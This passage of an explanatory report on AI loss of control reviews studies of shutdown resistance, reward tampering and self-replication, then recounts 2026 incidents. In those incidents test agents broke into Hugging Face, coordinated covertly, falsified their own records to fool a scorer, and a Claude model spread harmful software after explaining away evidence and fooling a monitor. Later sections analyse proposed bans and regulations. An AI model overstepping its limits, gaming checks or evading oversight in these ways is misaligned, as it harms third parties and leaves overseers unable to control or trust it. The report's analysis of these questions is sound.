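Uuk and colleagues also rate loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible". This rating refers to the strength of the evidence, not the probability, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The researchers didn't calculate the overall rating from the eight others, because nobody knows which combination of properties would be enough for an AI to escape control.

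Two of the experiments show why the grades are so low. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into staged crises in which someone was about to shut them down, and found that models acted to prevent it. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, and some models reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

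Only Phuong and colleagues (2025) provided strong evidence in either direction. The models in their study failed tests of situational awareness, but situational awareness is also the one property on which more lenient raters could have reversed the verdict.

The three raters often disagreed. They were unanimous on 45 of the 75 grades, split two to one on 29, and each chose a different grade for the last. Any two of them therefore agreed about 73% of the time. But 79% of all their ratings were "caution", so they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it comes to

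$\kappa = \dfrac{0.729 - 0.642}{1 - 0.642} \approx 0.24$

Uuk and colleagues point out that kappa understates agreement when one grade is so common, and that a measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. Because raters chose the middle grade, "caution", four times out of five, most of the verdicts were also bound to be weak.

### Two replication studies that disagree

Autonomous replication is central to the threat model for uncontrollable agents, and Uuk and colleagues found two studies of it, both from 2025. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could replicate themselves without human help. Black and colleagues tested many of the separate tasks that replication would require and concluded that models still fell short.

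The raters graded both studies "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria. One therefore counted as weak evidence for the property and the other as weak evidence against it, which makes the verdict "speculative" under the rules for combining studies. The label is a little misleading because it usually means that a study had a serious flaw, but here it means that two equally good studies disagreed.

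The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Pan and colleagues tested a few complete scenarios, while Black and colleagues tested a wider range of individual skills. An agent might be able to copy itself to an easily accessible computer but not to pay for one. Neither study showed an AI system sustaining itself without help while it acquired resources, avoided detection and expanded. Nor did either measure how quickly defenders would remove the copies, which would determine whether an escaped population grew or died out.

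*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the replication ability measured by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts. In other laboratories' controlled tests, models have tried to copy themselves, but usually in response to something specific in the scenario. Models therefore seem to be gaining the ability to replicate well before the tendency to do so. This is only limited reassurance, because a person can tell an agent to spread. According to the paper, even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents.

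### Why the evidence may stay weak

Uuk and colleagues assessed only models released up to the middle of 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so findings that models could not do something are the most likely to be out of date. They also excluded passive loss of control, so their findings don't cover gradual disempowerment. They judged each property separately, although some may reinforce one another. For instance, a model that can tell when someone is testing it can more easily hide what it can do.

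The most realistic test of autonomous replication would be to release an agent on the internet and see whether anyone could get rid of it, but no responsible researcher would do that. For this reason, Uuk and colleagues think that tests of the most dangerous properties may never have high external validity, whatever the models can do.

This argument is sound, but people could use it to excuse any amount of weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), whom the review cites, compare research on scheming AI to 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language. They warn that researchers may again be reading humanlike strategy into behaviour without proper controls. Uuk and colleagues partly share the worry. They chose influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones, so their sample probably exaggerates the danger, but even that sample provided only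 weak evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Casper and Mindermann cited the report and repeated its judgement in August 2026, but added that there were early signs that highly autonomous systems were "an imminent concern". By then, there was also evidence from several incidents that researchers had not staged.

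### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from one another. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal system.

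METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

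Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. METR inferred that they then tried to fool the automated scorer because they believed it would also check how they had got their answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

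The agents cooperated more closely than most earlier experiments had tested for. One coordinated much of the research into cheating and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer would react and pass on the information. Ending their own runs fits badly with the simplest version of the argument from instrumental goals, in which an agent tries to stay switched on. The general argument fits better, because the agents gathered access and information that would help with almost any task, and gave up their own runs when that helped more.

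The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and apparently experimental. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but investigators rely on the same records and could be misled too.

According to OpenAI's own account, published later, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

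Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and cut off access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Many of the agents' runs had already ended the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not realise its agents might be responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model, although it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

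OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and some had reached the internet by May 26. At the end of June, agents took administrator control of the internal system they were using for messages. A security alert led staff to the test responsible, but they decided there was no need to stop it. When the system crashed a week later, OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet.

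The agents that outwitted OpenAI over two months came from different runs, and most lasted only as long as their tasks. But the research model had been in training while the earlier messages and internet access were available, so it may have learned there that looking for such routes worked. Although none of the earlier agents had copied itself, later agents could also use what they had left behind. On July 19, agents based on a different unreleased model found stored material from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's system.

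METR's findings also have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR marks. There were far too many transcripts to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

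### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August. In each case an outside partner had built the test, and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so these models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

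Anthropic considered Claude Mythos 5's behaviour the worst. The model put harmful software on a public site from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September after a longer investigation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model admitted more readily that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same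 evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue, and that the model was reckless about the harm this might do. This matters for control because better information would correct an honest mistake about where the model was, but would do much less for a model that explains the information away. The model's reasoning would also have fooled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

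The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. That was partly luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic repeated the run. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had worked with other agents, tried to hide what they were doing or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

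Such behaviour was rare. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have had a working connection, so the rate among those that did could be higher. Even at one in 23,500, a million similar runs would produce dozens of break-ins.

Careless set-up cannot explain every case. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Two other companies had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

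### How much control people lost

The table compares the incidents for which OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic have published details.

| Agents | What outsiders lost | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Credentials, some internal data and private code | About two days in Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests a week later |
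| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials, several hundred rows of a company's data and some deleted records | Four runs of 10 to 34 hours | The runs finished |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials from a security company, and access to its database | The harmful software was online for about an hour | The site's automatic defences removed the software |
| Anthropic's research model | Access to a company's systems | Part of one run | The model stopped by itself |
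| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to several outside systems | Part of one run in January | Anthropic discovered it in August, long after the run |

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, all of these are deviations. Nothing the companies have disclosed suggests damage anywhere near the $1.4 billion that marks a bounded loss of control, let alone a strict one. The incident at Hugging Face came closest to something worse, mainly because of what the agents might have done with their access. Many organisations build software on the models the company hosts, so if the agents had altered those models instead of learning about a scorer, the same break-in could have spread harm to thousands of other computers.

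Whether these deviations count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under the 2026 Safety Report's wording they do not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. They might count under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which depends only on whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes. For several days in July OpenAI arguably could not, because it did not know that it needed to stop the tests, although it was able to. This is the danger Wiener had described.

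Slow detection was the most consistent failure. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, and the company began to contain them 12 days later. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest incident, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The delays did limited harm because these agents were not copying themselves, but similar delays could do far more harm with self-copying agents.

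### What the incidents imply about uncontrollable AI

The incidents support von Wendt's claim that an AI does not have to be superintelligent to get past human safeguards. Few people would call any of these models superintelligent. GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and it is disputed whether even Astra is AGI. Yet OpenAI's agents got out of their enclosure, then got out again after repairs. They partly made up for their individual limits by working in large numbers, as Karnofsky had suggested AIs might. METR found that together they reached milestones none of them could have reached alone.

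The incidents do not show that any of these systems was uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense. Most of the time, nobody was trying to stop them. When Hugging Face and OpenAI did respond, they succeeded within days and without unacceptable losses. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. To keep running after that, they would have needed to copy a large AI model to other powerful machines and keep it hidden there, and these incidents provide no evidence that they could have done so.

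Both companies also point out that they had switched off safeguards that protect their released products. Anthropic later tested those safeguards on its three main incidents and found that one set would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two. This suggests that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such behaviour. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which will always have to test new models, usually their most capable, with some safeguards off.

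On the optimistic reading, the incidents were failures that people might learn from in time. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests, and Anthropic has added monitoring that it says would reliably catch the same behaviour. Newer Claude models also did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. However, they did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real one.

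A pessimist would reply that OpenAI's agents put their effort into deceiving an automated scorer and hardly tried to avoid people. They left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to find. A later group that put as much effort into hiding from its developers might keep running inside the company for much longer. If it also gained access to the systems meant to detect it, the developers might not know there was anything to switch off.

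California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Sponsors of bans on superintelligence have cited the incidents, although none involved a superintelligence. The evidence of an uncontrollable AI would be stronger if an agent had kept running on other people's computers for weeks while capable defenders tried to remove it, but no company has reported this.

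## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Several of the laws that politicians proposed after the 2026 incidents have superintelligence in their titles, although the AI systems behind the incidents were not superintelligent. In September 2026, legislators in both the US Congress and the British parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Some of the definitions in these proposals depend more on whether people could stop a system than on how intelligent it is.

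In October 2025, before the incidents, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. Bengio, Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the statement.

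The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. Control matters only as a condition for lifting the ban, so even an obedient superintelligence would be forbidden until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, which a law would have to do.

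### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar, would ban any AI system that meets either of two tests. The performance test compares the system's mental abilities with people's, and the disempowerment test is based on whether the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The performance test seems to have become narrower before the bill was introduced on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the bill itself describe a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says the bill covers a system that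 beats people in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds" rather than "matches".

The scope of a ban depends on whether it covers systems that match people or only those that exceed them. In the Google DeepMind grid, a general system that matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks is at Level 2, "Competent AGI", so a ban on systems that match people would also ban AGI. If a system has to exceed the best person in each field, the ban would start only at Level 5. The summary doesn't specify which people a system has to match.

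The disempowerment test is closer to von Wendt's idea of uncontrollable AI, because it depends on what a system could do to people rather than how intelligent it is. A system that was extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion might meet it without being AGI. But the test also covers a system that obeys its owner, if it is powerful enough, and leaves out one that nobody can remove from a few thousand office computers. In the summary, disempowering humanity includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing it, and a program that flooded an election with convincing lies might undermine one without threatening humanity.

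Sanders and Casar justify their proposed ban on superintelligence mostly in terms of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar calls on Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control". The release also extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In the summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of those abilities.

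The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines, according to Stan, as systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. Ten thousand chips would reach this threshold in about 29 days if each could do $10^{15}$ operations a second and used 40% of its capacity for useful work. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

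### Whether the bill would ban existing models

GPT-6 Astra might already fail the performance test as worded in the early summary. A prosecutor could list the fields in which Astra matches or exceeds most people, including mathematics and programming, and quote Greg Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI. The prosecutor could also cite the words "easily be modified", since better surrounding software greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that even a later version did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. They would probably win if the test requires a system to beat people at most tasks.

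*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that Sanders's bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six characteristics the bill lists. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

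Reason observes that the bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models hack into computers and automate research. If that is accurate, the bill would ban those models even if nobody showed that they were superintelligent. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and narrow systems such as medical image readers would probably stay legal. But it is hard to see how the best public models could. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified records of their work, so a model like theirs might have at least two of the characteristics the bill forbids.

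Whether AI already "greatly" accelerates research is less clear. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. Narayanan, commenting on other figures from Anthropic, warns that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. But as Reason notes, the word "automate" in the bill has no adverb before it, so a company could break the law even if its research got no faster.

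### A British definition without intelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The bill was the work of ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system's intelligence with anyone's.

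The draft's definition of superintelligence is almost the same as von Wendt's definition of uncontrollable AI. Von Wendt's doesn't specify whose countermeasures the system has to defeat, but the draft's does. Under the draft, a system that can outwit a company's security team doesn't qualify unless it can also defeat the state's countermeasures.

The draft is vaguer about how completely a system must defeat the authorities. Read literally, it might cover a narrow AI program that hid a spy ring from the intelligence services, even if anyone who found the program could switch it off. It also covers a system that would defeat the authorities only on its owner's orders, because the test is what the system can do. That test is relative to British institutions, so a system could legally stop being a superintelligence if the police got better equipment.

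Nobody could safely test whether an AI can defeat an army, so the draft relies on four "precursor skills" that are easier to measure: breaking into computers, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. The four skills resemble Sotala's crucial capabilities.

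Trying to build a superintelligence, or being reckless about the risk of building one, would be a crime. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A company could therefore commit an offence by training a model to break into computers by itself, even if the aim was to find and fix their flaws. Individuals could get life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

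The draft separately bans work on automating AI research unless a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each important stage. The passage Reason quotes from the American bill has no such exception. It bans systems with the *capacity* to automate research, however closely people supervise them. Narayanan's reasoning supports the British approach. He argues that people can stay in control while AI does most of the work if they have enough opportunities to oversee it. A closed loop in which AI improves AI could remove those opportunities, so he considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing thresholds.

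Inspectors would have the power to test a company's AI themselves and to bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results. This would stop a company from training its models to pass the government's tests, but a model could still recognise a test on its own.

### The kill switch amendment

Sobel also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to another British bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a government minister order data centres in the UK to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "and" suggests that a system has to be able to do all three. A system that escaped oversight and crippled British hospitals might not qualify if the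 rest of the world was unaffected.

The amendment would give the government another countermeasure, but would not prohibit anyone from building such a system. The switch would work well against agents that need a British data centre to run, much as OpenAI's agents needed their developer's computers. It would do little about copies on home computers or servers abroad, and ministers might hesitate to use it if hospitals and banks relied on the same data centres.

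### Aguirre's compute limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes avoiding the problem of definition by capping the computation an AI system can use, at $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running. Inspectors can count chips and measure their electricity use without having to define intelligence or control.

The training cap is 100 times the threshold for the American pause. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take almost eight years to reach it, but a million would take only 29 days. Without the running cap, a developer could train a model legally and then run an enormous number of copies. Even with that cap, a system could consist of a million human-level AIs if each needed $10^{14}$ operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed.

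Compute is also an unreliable guide to what a system can do. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would be as capable as one that needed $8.1 \times 10^{26}$, or 81 times as many, at the start. A fixed cap would then allow much more dangerous systems than its designers intended, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

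### The proposals applied to the five test systems

The table shows which of the five test systems each proposal would probably cover. For the American performance test, it uses the stricter wording that the press reported in late September.

| Proposal | Worm | Grid controller | Escaped agents | Obedient superintelligence | Resistant superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | No | Yes, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Yes |
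| US bill: performance test | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| US bill: disempowerment test | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| US bill: precursor characteristics | No | Probably not | Yes, because they can hack | Yes | Yes |
| UK bill | No. It cannot adapt | Probably not | Only if they could seriously threaten national security by defeating the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Kill switch amendment | No | No | Probably not | Unclear. It could escape oversight but does not | Yes |
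| Aguirre's limits | No | No, unless it uses far more compute than it needs | Only if they exceed a cap | Only if it exceeds a cap | Only if it exceeds a cap |

The escaped agents are the only system in the table that resembles anything people faced in 2026, but most of the definitions exclude them. Axios reported that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill. The ban on precursors is the bill's only provision that could have prevented the attack, and it would have done so by banning nearly every leading model.

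None of the proposals would prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People could come to depend on many obedient systems that each fall below every threshold. The grid controller would be legal everywhere, even though its operators are afraid to switch it off.

### The case for a ban

The main advantage of a ban on capabilities, as with any capability-based rule, is that it can take effect before anyone loses control. Legislators could repeal the ban if superintelligence turned out to be controllable, but people might have no way to reverse the mistake of allowing superintelligence that they couldn't control.

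Nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence in practice, and supporters of a ban think developers should have to do so before building one. Their case therefore doesn't depend on proving that control is impossible. Some supporters work at AI companies. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

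A law could also make it easier for companies to keep their promises. In their press release, the sponsors quote commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and complain that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which halted training of its research model in July, though only after the model's agents had attacked another company. A ban would stop all the companies at once, at least within one country, so none would lose ground to its rivals by stopping alone.

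People who accept Nielsen's argument have a further reason to ban superintelligence rather than uncontrollable AI. If the basic danger is the power that a superintelligence gives its owner, a law that banned only uncontrollable systems would still let a dictator have one that obeys him. Von Wendt wanted to drop the comparison with human intelligence, but in this case it makes the law more protective because the ban also covers controllable superintelligence.

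### Vagueness, lost benefits and foreign rivals

Reason's most serious complaint is that the American bill would punish people for what a system could do instead of for harm it has done, and that its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A researcher who could face 20 years in prison needs to know in advance which experiments are legal, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence gives little guidance because almost any improvement in AI might do so.

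The British draft does more about this. Ministers would have to publish their reasoning for each precaution they required, including evidence that it was not broader than necessary, and review it at least every six months. The draft also promises rules to protect people who report accidental results. But the precursor skills raise the same problem again, because an expert would have to judge whether a model's improvement was "meaningful". A ban on superintelligence alone may be too vague to enforce in time, while a list of measurable warning signs is easier to enforce but covers many systems nowhere near superintelligence.

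A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical discoveries. Suppose superintelligence would save ten million people a year, and a ban would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the ban would save 80 million lives on average, and the delay would have caused as many deaths after eight years. If the ban reduced the chance of extinction by ten points, the delay would take 80 years to cause as many deaths as the ban prevented. These figures are invented, but people who agree about the benefits can disagree completely about a ban for this reason, because they differ on how much it would reduce the risk. Since the deaths from delay add up every year, the example is also a reason to prefer the Statement's approach, which would let the ban end, over the permanent ban in the American bill.

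Supporters can answer that most of the benefits don't require the systems they want to ban. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Drexler's separate services and Bengio's Scientist AI are attempts to get such benefits without a dangerous agent. But the American performance test would make this approach harder, because a Scientist AI that answered questions better than people in most fields could count as a superintelligence, even if it had no goals and could barely act. The British definition would probably not cover it unless someone turned it into an agent, because a system that only answers questions could not defeat the police.

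The remaining problem is that other countries could still develop superintelligence. The British draft covers only activities that take place substantially in the UK. "Organisational" steps count, so a company couldn't escape the law by renting computers abroad if its researchers still directed the work from London. But it could move the researchers too. An American ban would cover more of the leading companies, so opponents worry more about its effect on competition with China. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

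Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban, and the American sponsors also want to use export controls. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement exists. Trump said that the US was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, a short pause would not give China the lead, but a permanent ban without an agreement eventually might. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, but a government would need to be confident of that before it let a rival go ahead.

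### Prospects after the US elections

The American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

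Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". An earlier Senate bill with its own definition of superintelligence, S. 2938, would direct officials to propose ways to prevent or manage it instead of banning it outright.

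Casar seems to have concluded that a smaller bill has better prospects. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement but not superintelligence. Reason says the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The British draft's rule about human approval at each stage could be a starting point for a definition.

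The British government won't support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Private members' bills, which individual members of parliament introduce without the government, rarely become law. The kill switch amendment had a more promising route into law because it was attached to a government bill, but ControlAI counted only a little over ten MPs supporting it.

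In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", despite considerable uncertainty about both. In the Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko asked only for a consultation that would consider compulsory safety testing, which is much closer to what the government might accept. Sobel presents the bill partly as a way to force the government to confront the issue. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and Sobel wants Britain to put the subject on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

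## Rules that address loss of control directly

Legislators can also write rules about loss of control itself, without deciding what counts as AGI or superintelligence. The European Union and California adopted such rules in 2025, and two US senators proposed others. All three were written before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents are a fair test of them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

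The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

This definition doesn't mention intelligence, and it doesn't require the loss of control to be harmful or permanent. The word "or" makes it ambiguous. For example, people might still be able to switch a model off but no longer be able to correct its behaviour. They have lost control if losing one of the three abilities is enough, but not if they must lose all three.

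Before releasing a model, a signatory has to go through these steps:

1. Write scenarios in which people could lose control of the model.
2. Test what the model can do and what it tends to do, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one.
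4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise, add safeguards and assess the model again.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

Signatories also have to run lighter checks during development. But each company defines its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so a lenient company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The report at least shows regulators the reasoning they would need to challenge.

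Companies must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) out of secure storage.

Each reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly has more time after an incident to report it. OpenAI realised on July 20, 2026, that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face. A five-day deadline would have expired on July 25, 17 days after the agents had reached the internet.

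### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 289 days to reach that threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so if a company starts with a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ of its own, the resulting model is covered. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

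The Act is mainly about "catastrophic risk". In the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
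- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The last item is close to von Wendt's idea of uncontrollable AI, and a model doesn't need any particular level of intelligence to meet it. But evading control is a catastrophic risk only if it could cause harm on this scale. The $1 billion threshold is similar to the lower boundary that Stix and colleagues proposed for a bounded loss of control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, 20 separate break-ins that cost $100 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they total $2 billion.

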